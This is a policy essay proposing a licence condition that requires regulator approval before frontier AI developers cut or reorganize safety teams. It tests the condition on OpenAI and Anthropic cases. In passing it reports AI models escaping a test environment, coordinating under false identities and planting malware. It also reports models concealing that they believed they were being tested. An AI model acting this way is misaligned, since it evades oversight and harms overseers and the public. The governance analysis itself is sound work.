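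| Shrinking | Total cuts reach a third of baseline posts or computing power, or remove the last person with a required skill | Total cuts reach 15% | Total cuts stay below 15% |
| Using AI agents | Agents make the final judgement on test results | Agents replace staff in designing tests | Agents run tests that staff design and check |
| Reducing authority | The head of testing can no longer delay a release | The permitted delay becomes shorter | The paperwork for a delay changes |

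The row on agents is new. It follows the British approach, under which replacing an employee with a contractor needs review but replacing one with an equally qualified employee normally does not.

A change that fits several categories goes in the strictest one. As in Britain, the developer must ignore planned precautions when it classifies a change, and someone independent of the proposal must check the classification. The regulator can move a change to a stricter category.

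The percentages work badly for small teams. Losing one person from a team of four is a 25% cut, which might be serious or might not matter. Call-in is a reasonable default because the regulator can let the change go ahead after a brief review.

Drafters will probably put too much in the approval column, since nobody wants to be blamed for leaving something out. If the regulator approves nearly every application of a certain type without changes, that type probably belongs in the call-in column. But the approval rate may also be high because developers drop their worst plans before applying. The regulator could ask them, in confidence, which plans they abandoned.

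### Step 5: specify the application

An application should give the reason for the change and assess the risks during and after the transition. Its most important part is a table that lists, for every task in the baseline, who will be responsible for it, how much time they will have and what work they will give up to make room. A developer that wanted to move its biological testers into a product group would have to state who would test the next model, who would set that person's budget and who could delay the release.

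An application should name the people who will take on the work, so "The evaluations organization will continue this work" is not an adequate answer. Applications that name only departments are a sign that the form is being treated as a formality. The Safety Directors Forum warns that paperwork added only to satisfy a regulator encourages a culture concerned with appearing to comply. A page limit might help, as might requiring the manager who will take on the work to sign the table, because that manager has the most to lose from an unrealistic promise.

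Affected staff should be able to comment before the developer applies, as employees can at Californian refineries. Under the draft, staff can also write to the regulator without showing management, for example to warn that an important test depends on a script only one of them can run.

A plan for reversing the change is realistic only while the staff are still there. The developer can keep the old test systems running, preserve the testers' access to models and delay redundancies until the new arrangement has handled a release. ONR's guide mentions "shadow working", in which a licensee tries out the planned arrangement before depending on it. An AI developer could have the old and new groups test the same model separately and compare their findings. If the new group missed a dangerous ability that the old one caught, the regulator would have much better evidence of how the new arrangement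 performs than an organization chart could provide.

Approvals should also expire. ONR expects a licensee to check that an approved proposal is still valid if implementation is delayed. The draft allows three months, since the developer may have a much more capable model by then.

### Step 6: set the time limits and exceptions

For changes under call-in, the draft copies Britain's period of 20 working days and lets the change go ahead if the regulator does not respond in that time. For changes that need approval, the regulator has 40 working days, with one extension of 20 for difficult cases, and silence does not count as consent. If the regulator misses the deadline, the developer can ask a court to order a decision. This protects the developer from indefinite delay without letting a serious change go ahead just because the regulator missed a deadline.

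The regulator's time limit should start when the application contains everything on a published list. Regulators can evade a time limit by repeatedly asking for more information and stopping the clock each time, so the draft allows only one pause. An auditor should check whether this works by comparing the official processing time with the number of calendar days developers waited.

Staff can resign without permission, and a developer can appoint an equally qualified replacement without applying. If the head of a function leaves, the developer must tell the regulator within five working days and name someone to act in the role. But using the vacancy to change the function's reporting line is a reorganization and needs the usual approval. *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* (Chen, 2026) describes a departure combined with such a change, in which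 an executive responsible for both research and safety would take over the departing head's role. The developer can also dismiss someone immediately for misconduct. The regulator does not judge the employment dispute, but the post stays in the baseline.

Some changes are too urgent to wait for the regulator's approval. If a developer suspects that a tester is stealing a model's weights, it may need to suspend the whole team's access that afternoon. The draft lets it act immediately, provided it notifies the regulator within 24 hours. The change ends after 20 working days unless the regulator agrees to extend it. Under ARI's blueprint, the government's emergency orders to developers would similarly lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend them.

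Only a threat to safety or security should qualify as an emergency, not a competitor's launch. An auditor should be suspicious if a developer tends to declare emergencies just before releases.

Temporary changes need a fixed end date and a plan for what follows, as ONR expects. The draft treats a temporary change as permanent if the developer releases a frontier model during the change. This covers releases made during changes too short to meet a 90-day threshold like the one California uses for refineries.

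### Step 7: provide checks and sanctions

The FRONTIER Act contains a fairly complete system of outside checks. Large developers would have an annual audit of their internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for safety. The largest would also need a licensed verifier, which would report at least every six months. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it was responding to any recommendations, and the verifier would then have seven days to decide whether the response was adequate.

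Two of the bill's provisions could apply to a reorganization between reports. A verifier would have seven days to report that new information had invalidated an earlier favourable finding. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment after a "substantial modification" to a developer's operations. The U.S. House text defines that term only for models, so developers might argue that moving staff did not qualify. A licence condition should mention reorganizations explicitly.

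ARI's blueprint would instead create a permanent government team, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks, to examine developers' safety practices. Examiners who visited every week would probably hear about a reorganization before the formal notice arrived. They might also grow too sympathetic to the people they worked with, so ARI wants examination teams to rotate.

Staff need a confidential way to report a shortage to the regulator without alleging that anyone has broken the law. A tester who reports that nobody has replaced the team's virologist may not know whether the vacancy breaches the licence. Under ARI's proposal, a whistleblower's report could lead to a special examination.

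The regulator can halt a change that is still under way. If the change is complete, the regulator can order the developer to restore the safety function's budget, authority and reporting line, and to hire outside testers until it has rebuilt the team.

Fines alone may not be enough to deter breaches. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that operated without a current registration would pay $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is at most about 0.1% of average annual AI spending for developers in the bill's largest category, which have spent at least $10 billion on AI over three years. Managers would be less likely to ignore the fines for breaching the bill's reporting rules, which could reach $1 million a day.

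A stronger sanction is to bar the developer from releasing a new frontier model, or starting to train one, while a function that the model depends on cannot be carried out. This gives managers a direct reason to restore the function. Existing services and urgent security fixes could continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes that developers notify the government before large training runs and, eventually, obtain its approval. It notes that these runs take a lot of time, money and planning, so a check before the start should cost much less than an interruption halfway through.

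Testers could abuse the sanction by threatening to resign together the week before a launch, or a competitor could hire them away to delay it. The draft therefore lets approved outside testers fill in. A developer could also appoint a head of testing with no staff and announce that the post was filled, so the rule requires that the testing function be able to perform its baseline tasks.

Finally, the regulator needs penalties of varying severity. If the only serious sanction is revoking the licence, the regulator will probably never use it. Leaving a team understaffed after repeated warning letters would show that the developer did not expect to lose its licence.

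### A model clause

The clause below puts these choices into plain words. A schedule to the licence would list the functions, and the baseline would contain the details.

1. The licensee must give every function in the schedule enough people, skills, computing power, access to models and authority to do its work.
2. The licensee must keep a baseline for each function and review it every year and before each frontier training run. Only the regulator can accept a lower baseline.
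3. The licensee must get the regulator's written approval before it:
   - ends a function or leaves nobody in overall charge of it;
   - puts a function under anyone below the chief executive who is also responsible for launches or revenue;
   - brings total cuts to a third of a function's baseline posts or computing power, or removes the last person with a required skill;
   - removes a function's authority to delay a release;
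   - lets AI systems make the final judgement on test results.
4. The licensee must give 20 working days' notice of any other change that brings total cuts to 15%, transfers a function to another group or senior manager, shortens the delay it can impose, or uses AI systems to replace staff in designing tests. If the regulator calls in the change during that time, the licensee must wait for approval.
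5. The licensee must record all other changes to a function in a register that inspectors can read. It must count related changes together and ignore planned precautions when it classifies them.
6. An application must explain the reason and the risks, name who will do each task, and include a plan for reversing the change. Affected staff may comment directly to the regulator.
7. The regulator must decide within 40 working days of receiving a complete application, and may extend this once by 20. Silence is not approval.
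8. Anyone may resign, and the licensee may appoint an equally qualified replacement without approval. If a function becomes depleted, the licensee must report this within five working days and submit a recovery plan. The regulator will not penalize an honest report.
9. In a safety or security emergency, the licensee may make a temporary change at once. It must tell the regulator within 24 hours and end the change within 20 working days unless the regulator agrees to extend it.
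10. Anyone who works for the licensee may report a change or shortage to the regulator in confidence. The licensee must not punish them for it.
11. The regulator may halt a change or order the licensee to restore a function. While a function cannot do its baseline tasks, the licensee must not release or start training a frontier model that depends on it, unless testers approved by the regulator do the work.

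## Three reorganizations tested against the condition

No frontier AI developer has held a licence of this kind, so OpenAI broke no licence condition when it dissolved Superalignment or divided up its Preparedness work. Testing the draft condition on those events requires inventing a licence, a regulator and a baseline for the company, and the results depend heavily on the details invented. The third case is about an invented developer whose managers make small cuts over time.

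Each case goes through the US commitment test, the British test of possible harm, and the model clause.

### Superalignment with a binding computing pledge

If OpenAI had received a licence in July 2023, when it announced its Superalignment team, and the regulator had relied partly on the team's research in granting it, research on controlling superintelligent systems would have been a listed function, with a baseline of about 25 posts. We also assume that the baseline included the company's promise to give the team 20% of its computing power over four years.

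That promise set no figure for the first year. Suppose the regulator had insisted on a quarterly figure, and OpenAI had agreed to 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. All of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to that. The first full calendar quarter after the promise ended in December 2023, so OpenAI would have been in breach by then, more than four months before it dissolved the team.

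If the licence set a quarterly minimum of 5%, nobody outside the company could tell whether it had breached the condition, because the sources did not give the team's actual share. A team with 6% would have met the requirement.

The US and British rules would both cover the shortage without treating it as a reorganization. Under the US rules, OpenAI would have failed to follow its accepted programme, and under the British rules, it would have failed to provide adequate resources. Under the model clause, the company would have had to report the shortage in early January and submit a recovery plan. The regulator could then have asked who was refusing the team's requests, and OpenAI, as a licensed company, would have had to answer. Kahn's sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and that Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, was among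 those who made the decisions. Neither answered Kahn's questions.

The tests give different results for the dissolution itself. Under the commitment test, it would need approval because OpenAI ended work it had promised to do. Under the British test, a manager could argue that the change was minor, since no model in 2024 was close to superintelligent and losing the research made no existing product more dangerous. But such research may take many years, so a gap that opened in 2024 might not cause harm until it was too late to fill. Both arguments are reasonable, which is a problem for a test that relies on managers to choose the category. Managers at a nuclear operator have an easier choice because they know which reactor a change could affect.

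The model clause would require approval regardless of the category, because OpenAI ended a listed function. An assurance that former members were continuing similar projects on other teams would not have been enough to get approval.

No version of the condition could have made Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike stay. The same goes for David Robinson, who wrote after quitting in 2026 that the company "has thrived by trial and error", as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) reported. But the regulator could have required several things after the resignations in 2024:

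- an acting head of the function within five working days;
- the remaining researchers and their computing budget kept together until it had decided on the application;
- a permanent head with enough authority to get computing power without being a co-founder.

A regulator could also have accepted a smaller research programme. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wanted to put more weight on testing models in development, and the regulator might have agreed that this did more for safety in 2024. OpenAI would then have had to ask for a lower baseline and defend it, instead of announcing a new approach after its researchers had resigned.

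Superalignment also exposes two gaps in the draft. The first is that the draft doesn't cover leaders who are absent but haven't left. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and played no part in directing it after November 2023, although he did not formally leave until the following May. The draft requires notice when the head of a function leaves, so OpenAI would not have had to report his absence for about six months. Britain's nuclear regulator expects a formal risk assessment when someone is absent for more than four weeks, and the draft should do the same.

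The second gap is in the sanctions. A regulator can block a release only if the model depends on the missing function, and no model in 2024 depended on research into superintelligence. The regulator would have had only fines and an order to restore the team. A licence could instead bar the developer from training models above a set level of capability until the research has produced an agreed result. Choosing the level and the result would be very hard, but without them the draft's strongest sanction does not protect long-term research.

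### Preparedness and the disputed disbandment

Suppose OpenAI held a licence in June 2026, before it merged safety with research and divided up the Preparedness work. The licence lists four functions: assessing cyber risk, assessing biological and chemical risk, assessing AI systems that improve themselves, and considering these risks together.

*OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026) was among the articles that repeated the Financial Times report, which OpenAI denied. Under the model clause, the regulator would not need to settle whether OpenAI disbanded a team. OpenAI would have needed approval if nobody was in overall charge. If Saachi Jain was in charge, as the company said, it would still have had to give 20 working days' notice of moving the work to other groups.

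Notice of a change at the end of July would have been due around the start of the month, shortly before the public learned that OpenAI was merging safety and research. The regulator could have examined both plans together.

The US test would be the most lenient. Its exemption for reorganizations would have let OpenAI judge for itself whether the assessors kept enough authority and independence, and the company evidently thought they did. The British test would probably be the strictest. Moving responsibilities between departments is normally a minor change, but bad assessments of catastrophic risk could hurt people far outside the company, so this change would probably fall in the highest category. The public record is not enough to determine what any regulator should then have decided.

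| What the regulator would check | What is public | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Someone responsible for each function | Research leaders cover cyber, biological and chemical risk, and AI self-improvement | What other work they have, and whether the handover left any task out |
| Resources | Nobody appears to have lost a job | Staff, skills and computing power for each function, before and after |
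| Independence | The leaders report to Jain, and Jain to the vice president of research and safety | Who sets their budgets and bonuses, and who can overrule them |
| Authority | OpenAI slowed its next model in early August | Who decided, and whether that person could do it again |
| A view of all the risks together | Jain oversees every area | How much time Jain has for it, and who combines the findings |
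| The transition | Nothing | Which tests were unfinished at the handover, and who finished them |

TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* (2026) described Jain in July as an interim head. Jain's predecessor, Johannes Heidecke, had been responsible for model alignment, a method of training models with explicit rules, and preparedness evaluations. If Jain took over all of that, considering the risks together was one of Jain's several jobs, and a British inspector would ask whether one person had time for them all.

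The security incident a few weeks earlier shows why somebody needs to do this job. According to The Next Web, models under evaluation escaped their test environment, acted together for months using false identities, and planted malware on Hugging Face, a site that much of the open-source AI industry depends on. A cyber specialist might have studied the malware and missed the coordination, which is closer to the problem of losing control of a model. But the breakout went undetected for months while the Preparedness team still existed, so a regulator should not treat a return to the old arrangement as the safe option.

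The best argument for the new arrangement, also from The Next Web, is that a central team can become a place where people file warnings without acting on them. Specialists who sit with the engineers may hear about a problem sooner. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, made a similar case for the July merger, writing that safety work would get "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less power to delay a product. Both could be right, since the team could hear about a problem earlier and still be less able to stop the launch.

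Based on the public facts, notice with call-in looks like the right level of control for dividing up the Preparedness work. A regulator that got good answers to the open questions should probably have allowed the change.

The July merger is a harder case, and the draft handles it badly. The model clause requires approval before a developer puts a safety function under an executive responsible for "launches or revenue". A head of research may formally be responsible for neither, so the merger would have needed only notice, even though a head of research may still be under pressure to finish the next model by a certain date. The American exemption requires independence from schedule as well as cost, and the clause should likewise cover executives responsible for training schedules. The drawback is that any developer moving evaluators into its research division would have to apply, even for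 good reasons.

### Three cuts of 9% and a new boss

The third case is invented. A licensee has 100 safety staff, divided equally among five listed functions, and its baseline requires all 100. It cuts the staff by 9% three times in a year, each time calling the cut an efficiency measure. Its managers then have the head of safety report to the head of product, who is responsible for launches, instead of to the chief executive.

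Suppose first that the regulator uses a simple rule, under which a cut needs approval if it removes at least 10% of current staff. None of the three cuts needs approval, because each removes only 9%. Together they leave 0.91 × 0.91 × 0.91, or about 75.4%, of the original staff, a total cut of 24.6%. Rounded to whole people, the licensee dismisses nine, then eight, then eight, leaving 75 of the original 100. Eight successive cuts of 9% would remove more than half the original staff without requiring approval.

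| Step | Staff left | Rule on cuts of 10% | US commitment test | British test | Model clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First cut | 91 | No control | Approval only if the licensee had promised staff numbers | Probably a register entry | Register entry |
| Second cut | 83 | No control | Approval only if the licensee had promised staff numbers | Probably notice, if managers count both cuts together | Notice with call-in |
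| Third cut | 75 | No control | Approval only if the licensee had promised staff numbers | Probably notice, if managers count all three together | Notice with call-in, after a correction to the wording |
| Head of safety moves under product | 75 | No control | Approval, because the safety staff lose independence from schedule | Notice or formal agreement, depending on the category | Approval |

The commitment test gives either the earliest warning or none, depending on what the licensee promised. If it promised 100 staff, it needs approval for the first cut, but if it promised "sufficient qualified personnel", it can make all three cuts without approval. NRC's *Quality assurance program change*, a rule that applies to the US Department of Energy, requires a report only every 24 months on changes that leave commitments intact. If an AI regulator used the same interval, it could learn about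 all three cuts from one filing, after 25 people had left.

The British test works best if managers planned the cuts as a single programme. They would then have to classify the whole programme at the start, and losing a quarter of the safety staff is hard to describe as minor. If three managers made the cuts without consulting one another, the test would depend on the licensee noticing the pattern when it reviewed past changes. Inspectors look for this kind of salami slicing, but they may find it late.

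If the cuts are spread evenly, the second one triggers the model clause's requirement to give notice and wait. The first takes one or two people from each function of 20, which is at most 10%. After the second, every function has lost three or four people, which is at least 15% of its baseline. The managers can't avoid this by spreading the cuts differently, because if total staff are down 17%, at least one function must be down 17% or more. If all nine people in the first cut came from a single function, it would lose 45% of its posts and the licensee would need approval straight away.

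The third cut exposes a mistake in the clause, which requires notice of a change that "brings total cuts to 15%". The licensee's lawyers could argue that the third cut needed no notice because the second had already brought the total to 15%. The clause should read "leaves total cuts at 15% or more".

Two of the draft's rules also conflict. If the regulator doesn't respond to the notice in time, the second cut goes ahead, but the baseline still requires the old number of posts. Thirty days later, the draft would treat each function as depleted, and the licensee would have to submit a plan to refill posts that the regulator had just let it cut. The simplest solution is to leave those posts out when counting vacancies but keep counting them towards total cuts. Other signs of depletion, such as late tests, would still apply.

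The cuts never reach a third of the baseline, so none of them needs approval unless the regulator calls it in. A distracted regulator could overlook the loss of 25 people and first look closely when the licensee applied to move the head of safety. It could refuse that move, and should consider the earlier cuts when deciding, but it could not easily get the 25 people back.

### A change of research priorities at Anthropic

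A change can affect safety work without being a reorganization. Anthropic's interpretability team studies what happens inside AI models. For years it mainly tried to explain models fully by breaking them down into parts that people can understand. On December 3, 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had moved towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months.

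One reason was that what a model writes is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is thinking. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason was a growing need to investigate misbehaviour, including cases where AI systems had attacked real people's computers.

If Anthropic held a licence and the team kept its staff, computing budget and reporting line, the change would probably be minor under the British test. If the change was a mistake, the researchers could return to their old work, whereas a developer that had dismissed them might never get them back.

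The commitment test depends on what Anthropic had promised. The company publishes safety goals and archives those it has completed or meaningfully changed. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) includes a February goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. The method had to do at least as well as all the outside participants in Anthropic's reward programme combined. Anthropic set a deadline of January 2027 and reported finishing in October. When it set the goal, it had only "moderate confidence" of success and warned that progress on a research problem could be hard to predict.

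A regulator could safely treat such a goal as a commitment to try, but developers would learn to set easier goals if the regulator held them to achieving it. If the regulator also required approval to abandon a line of research, scientists might spend months on an idea they no longer believed in while the application was pending.

The most serious objection to leaving such changes alone is that they can add up across the industry. Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar shift that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier, away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" and towards problems it could solve directly. If the leading developers all give up on fully understanding their models, there may be nobody left with comparable access to attempt it. But a condition on one company's licence is a poor way to fill a gap in the field. A government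 that wanted the research done could pay for it and require developers to give outside scientists access to their models.

As written, the draft requires a register entry for every change to a listed function, which could fill the register with routine changes in the laboratory's research ideas. The draft should therefore exclude changes of research topic or method that leave the baseline tasks intact.

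The exclusion would not cover tasks that the licence depends on. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The tool trains one copy of a model to describe the model's internal activity in words, and another to reconstruct that activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description probably carries real information. Using the tool, Anthropic found cases where Claude believed it was being tested but did not say so. This matters because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it would in use.

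If a regulator had relied on audits like these, the baseline would include them, and the team's new priorities would probably strengthen them. A team that instead stopped auditing models to work on a general theory would be ending a listed function, so it would need approval even if every researcher kept the same job, budget and manager.

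## Whether prior approval is worth its costs

The draft condition would have held up several of OpenAI's reorganizations while a regulator asked questions, and some of them may have been improvements. The case for accepting that cost has five premises:

1. The safety function lowers a risk that the licence exists to control.
2. Commercial pressure can lead a firm to weaken the function.
3. By the time a regulator learns of a completed change, it is too late to undo the damage.
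4. The regulator can tell harmful changes from harmless ones.
5. The harm avoided is greater than the cost of the reviews.

Nobody in AI governance appears to have argued publicly for or against giving a regulator this power, but researchers, developers and former staff have taken positions on related questions. *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* (Chen, 2026) reports that David Robinson wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for model releases. OpenAI has endorsed compulsory third-party reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*), and its head of global affairs has asked Congress for mandatory rules based on what models can do (Lehane, 2026, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*). The people cited below were also mostly writing about related questions, so their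 arguments may not fully apply here.

### Teams that managers ignore

Accidents in older industries support the first premise for some functions, though the evidence is weaker for staff who only advise. A firm can keep all its testers, read their report and launch the model anyway. According to Lawfare, Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School thinks any internal team will be swept away unless something in the company's basic structure can counterbalance the chief executive. Gadinis (2026) wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit board, whose job was to check Sam Altman, "dissolved on contact with him" (*Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*).

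Requiring approval could make neglect of safety teams worse. A manager who needs permission to close a team can instead cut its computing budget or stop inviting its head to launch meetings. If the rule covered only closures, neglect would become the easier option, and the regulator might protect a team that no longer did anything useful.

The draft addresses this by treating authority and computing power as part of the function, and by requiring a report when managers release a model despite the testers' objections. Auditors could help check this by comparing the testers' recommendations with what managers then did. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that testing models gives the most direct view of dangerous capabilities, but that governance audits cover more and stay useful for longer. These measures keep people in place who can give a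 warning, but they do not force a chief executive to listen, and a warning is useful only if somebody with power might act on it.

Prior approval also protects only the safety functions a developer already has. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published frameworks, and the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Only OpenAI and the South Korean company Naver scored above 25% for a board committee responsible for AI risk. Some developers may have an officer or committee that their framework doesn't mention. But where there is no risk officer, requiring approval to remove one achieves nothing, so the licence would first have to require the developer to have one.

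### Commercial pressure and innocent reasons

*OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib 2024) is the best-known argument that commercial pressure weakened a safety team. Peter Salib, a law professor, considered the innocent explanation that Superalignment had become obsolete and its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, were trying to stay relevant. He rejected it because both were talented enough to move to equally prestigious work making models more capable. He added that even if OpenAI had changed its mind about the danger, ten months was far too short to justify disbanding the team.

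The departures are good evidence that the two leaders meant what they said, but weaker evidence about the managers' motives, because people can sincerely disagree about which research will make AI safer. The company's refusals to give the team computing power are stronger evidence about those motives.

Firms also have commercial reasons to keep good testers. A dangerous release can lead to lawsuits, lost customers or, as Anthropic found in June 2026, government restrictions that take a product off the market. Still, these reasons don't refute the premise, which is only that pressure can weaken a safety function. Most of the damage from a catastrophe would also fall on people outside the company, so a firm that counts only its own losses will spend too little on prevention.

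Commercial pressure and honest reasons can also be hard to separate. In the July 2026 memo seen by WIRED, Mark Chen said faster training and shorter release cycles had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". If so, the merger was a reasonable response to a problem the company's own pace had created. A regulator would do better to ask whether the new arrangement can keep up with that pace than to look for bad motives.

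### Whether disclosure comes too late

Lawfare has also published the argument that harms that cannot be reversed or compensated call for intervention in advance, such as evaluations before a model's release. This supports controls on releases more directly than controls on reorganizations. Closing a testing team causes no immediate harm, so if the next release is four months away, a regulator that learns of the closure within a week can still insist on outside testers, provided it has some power over the release.

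Many people who study AI policy favour a lighter approach of this kind. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" in which early rules may entrench policies that do not work, while delay may leave society exposed to serious risks. They would let companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for government bodies to verify, an approach they see in California's SB 53. They call the law a first step, so the approach does not rule out stronger controls later.

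Verification could eventually take place inside the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators access to a developer's systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. It reports that chief executives of frontier AI companies have committed to hosting such assessments. An evaluator working inside the company would probably notice within days if half the testers had left. Staffing is not one of the first three areas the paper recommends covering, so it would have to be assessed as part of one of them: the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, security controls on those agents, or model alignment.

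The harm from discovering a reorganization late depends on which safety function it affected. A regulator could probably replace some biological testing with contractors before the next release. If the developer has stopped monitoring the agents it uses internally, those agents go unmonitored immediately, and the regulator has no period before a release in which to respond. Long-term research is the hardest to restore, because the researchers take unfinished ideas with them to other jobs. The case for prior approval is therefore good for monitoring and long-term research, but only moderate for testing that outsiders could do.

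### What a regulator can judge

A regulator would know much less than the firm about the work it was judging, and might not share the industry's view of what counts as a problem. When the Trump administration's concerns about Anthropic came to a head in 2026, government and industry had not agreed on how severe a "jailbreak" (a way of tricking a model past its safeguards) had to be to raise an alarm, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026). A reorganization would be harder to judge than a jailbreak, which officials can at least try for themselves, because they cannot run next year's tests under two different team structures and compare the results.

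The best reply is that the most serious changes often take the least expertise to judge. An inspector can ask who will test the next model for biological risk and whether that person can delay its release. If the firm cannot name anyone, the inspector does not need expertise in virology to refuse approval. But not every change leaves such an obvious gap. Merging safety teams under a capable head of research would require a judgement about people and incentives that a new regulator might well get wrong.

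Refusals are also more likely to be wrong when a larger share of the changes under review are harmless. Suppose a regulator refuses half of the harmful changes it reviews and one in ten of the harmless ones. If two in every 100 routine changes are harmful, it stops one of them and wrongly refuses about ten harmless changes. If 40 in every 100 grave changes are harmful, it stops 20 and wrongly refuses six. These rates are invented, but the pattern holds for any regulator that sometimes refuses harmless changes.

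A regulator also needs independence, which is in doubt in the United States. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the White House. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the government's own AI safety centre, a nominally independent part of the Commerce Department, had already been asked to report informally to a White House office. Under the draft condition, a developer that made the equivalent change to its testers' reporting line would at least have to notify the regulator.

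A president could press a regulator that lacked independence to refuse a harmless reorganization at a company that had criticized the administration, or to approve a harmful one at a company the president liked. Outsiders would find either abuse hard to prove because judgements about organization are so uncertain. A court could review the decision, but perhaps not before the staff concerned had left.

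*Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends avoiding overregulation in the short term while building the government's ability to act. A government that took this advice might start by requiring notice of reorganizations, use the notices to train inspectors, and add a power of approval once the inspectors had some experience. However, the worst reorganization could happen during the training period, before the government had the power to block it.

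### Separate and embedded teams

Regulators would also have no agreed picture of a good safety organization. Some people want a separate safety team, while others want specialists embedded in the groups that build the models.

Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024) reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI have all defended breaking up separate teams by saying that safety work should happen throughout the company. Critics told Axios that a dedicated team is the best way to secure resources for the work and representation when managers make decisions.

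The fullest defence of embedding comes from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who later worked on AI policy in the Trump White House and now works at OpenAI. In *On AI Alignment and 'Superalignment'*, Ball (2024) called the end of Superalignment probably healthy, arguing that engineers start to see a separate safety team as an internal regulator and discount its warnings even when they are right. He added that such a team can also become preoccupied with compliance and miss risks that nobody assigned to it, as he thought had happened before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident. Several safety experts told The Information that separating Superalignment from the rest of OpenAI's research might have been a mistake, partly because of this "us-versus-them dynamic".

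Embedding can also let engineers respond to an evaluator's finding sooner, before they finish training the model. A separate team may not see the model until later, when fixing it would delay a launch.

Ball's evidence from accidents is less convincing than his account of office politics. He cites the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, where managers ignored concerns about foam, as an example of the harm in treating safety as a separate formality. But the Columbia investigators wanted safety engineers to be more independent. The Nimrod fire also counts against embedding safety specialists in other teams, since the specialists there worked in a team that also had to save money. Ball acknowledged that the accidents he cited had several causes, and that Superalignment, as a research team, did not closely match the watchdog he described.

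Independence matters most when someone has to recommend against a launch. A specialist whose manager will miss a deadline has a reason to describe a finding as minor. A separate team can also compare risks that specialists in different groups see only in part. A separate team is easier to hold to account, too. The Next Web observed that under OpenAI's old structure a named team was responsible for saying when a model had reached a critical threshold, so regulators, reporters and staff knew whom to ask afterwards.

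Companies can combine a central office with staff in each engineering team. Gadinis describes Microsoft's central Office of Responsible AI as working through "champions" in every engineering team. Since 2019 the company has reviewed over 1,900 proposed uses of AI that it considered sensitive, including 450 in the latest year. In one case it declined to supply live facial recognition for police body cameras. Microsoft also closed its ethics and society team, which suggests that a company can lose one separate team without ending central review. The number of cases does not measure how often reviewers stopped something that managers badly wanted to sell.

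Ball himself wrote that "some centralized safety oversight is essential", so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. No published comparison of AI developers shows whether separate or embedded safety teams prevent more harm, so a regulator should not generally prefer separate teams. It could approve a plan to embed the testers if somebody outside the product groups still monitored all the risks and had enough authority to delay a launch.

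### What approval would cost

Firms may not create teams they cannot later dissolve, which is probably the least obvious drawback of prior approval. Suppose a developer is considering a research team that would cost $10 million a year and has a one-in-four chance of finding anything useful. If managers can close it after a year, failure costs $10 million. If a regulator might make them keep it for three years, failure could cost $30 million, and they may decide not to try. OpenAI might never have announced Superalignment if it had needed a regulator's approval to dissolve the team later.

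The draft would exempt a new, speculative team unless the regulator came to rely on it, but this gives the developer a reason to keep quiet about promising work. No direct evidence shows how large the effect would be. However, the freedom to close safety teams has not led developers to create many of them. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight.

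Review may also keep a poor structure in place. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big worry about AI regulation was that "we'll lock ourselves in to some suboptimal dynamic". He meant AI rules in general, but the worry applies here. A baseline describes an organization that suited last year's models, and officials who accepted it may be reluctant to admit that it has stopped working. OpenAI's old Preparedness arrangement had not prevented the models' breakout, so preserving it could have been more dangerous than changing it.

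Some stability might do good, however. Stan counted the July 2026 merger as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organization under a research lead, and The Next Web repeated a Financial Times report that the reshuffles had frustrated staff. Managers who had to write a serious justification might reorganize less often, which would be a benefit only if the structure they kept was reasonable.

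Delay is easier to measure. Under the draft, a difficult application could take 60 working days, or 12 weeks, plus any pause for missing information. A developer could finish training a model in that time and have to test it under an arrangement its managers already think is inadequate. The US nuclear industry's estimate of roughly $9,000 per reactor per year shows that the paperwork can be cheap, but reactors do not change substantially every few months, as AI models can. Delay does most harm when the change would improve safety. The draft's emergency exception covers immediate threats, but would not cover a sensible improvement that could wait a few weeks, even if waiting did some harm.

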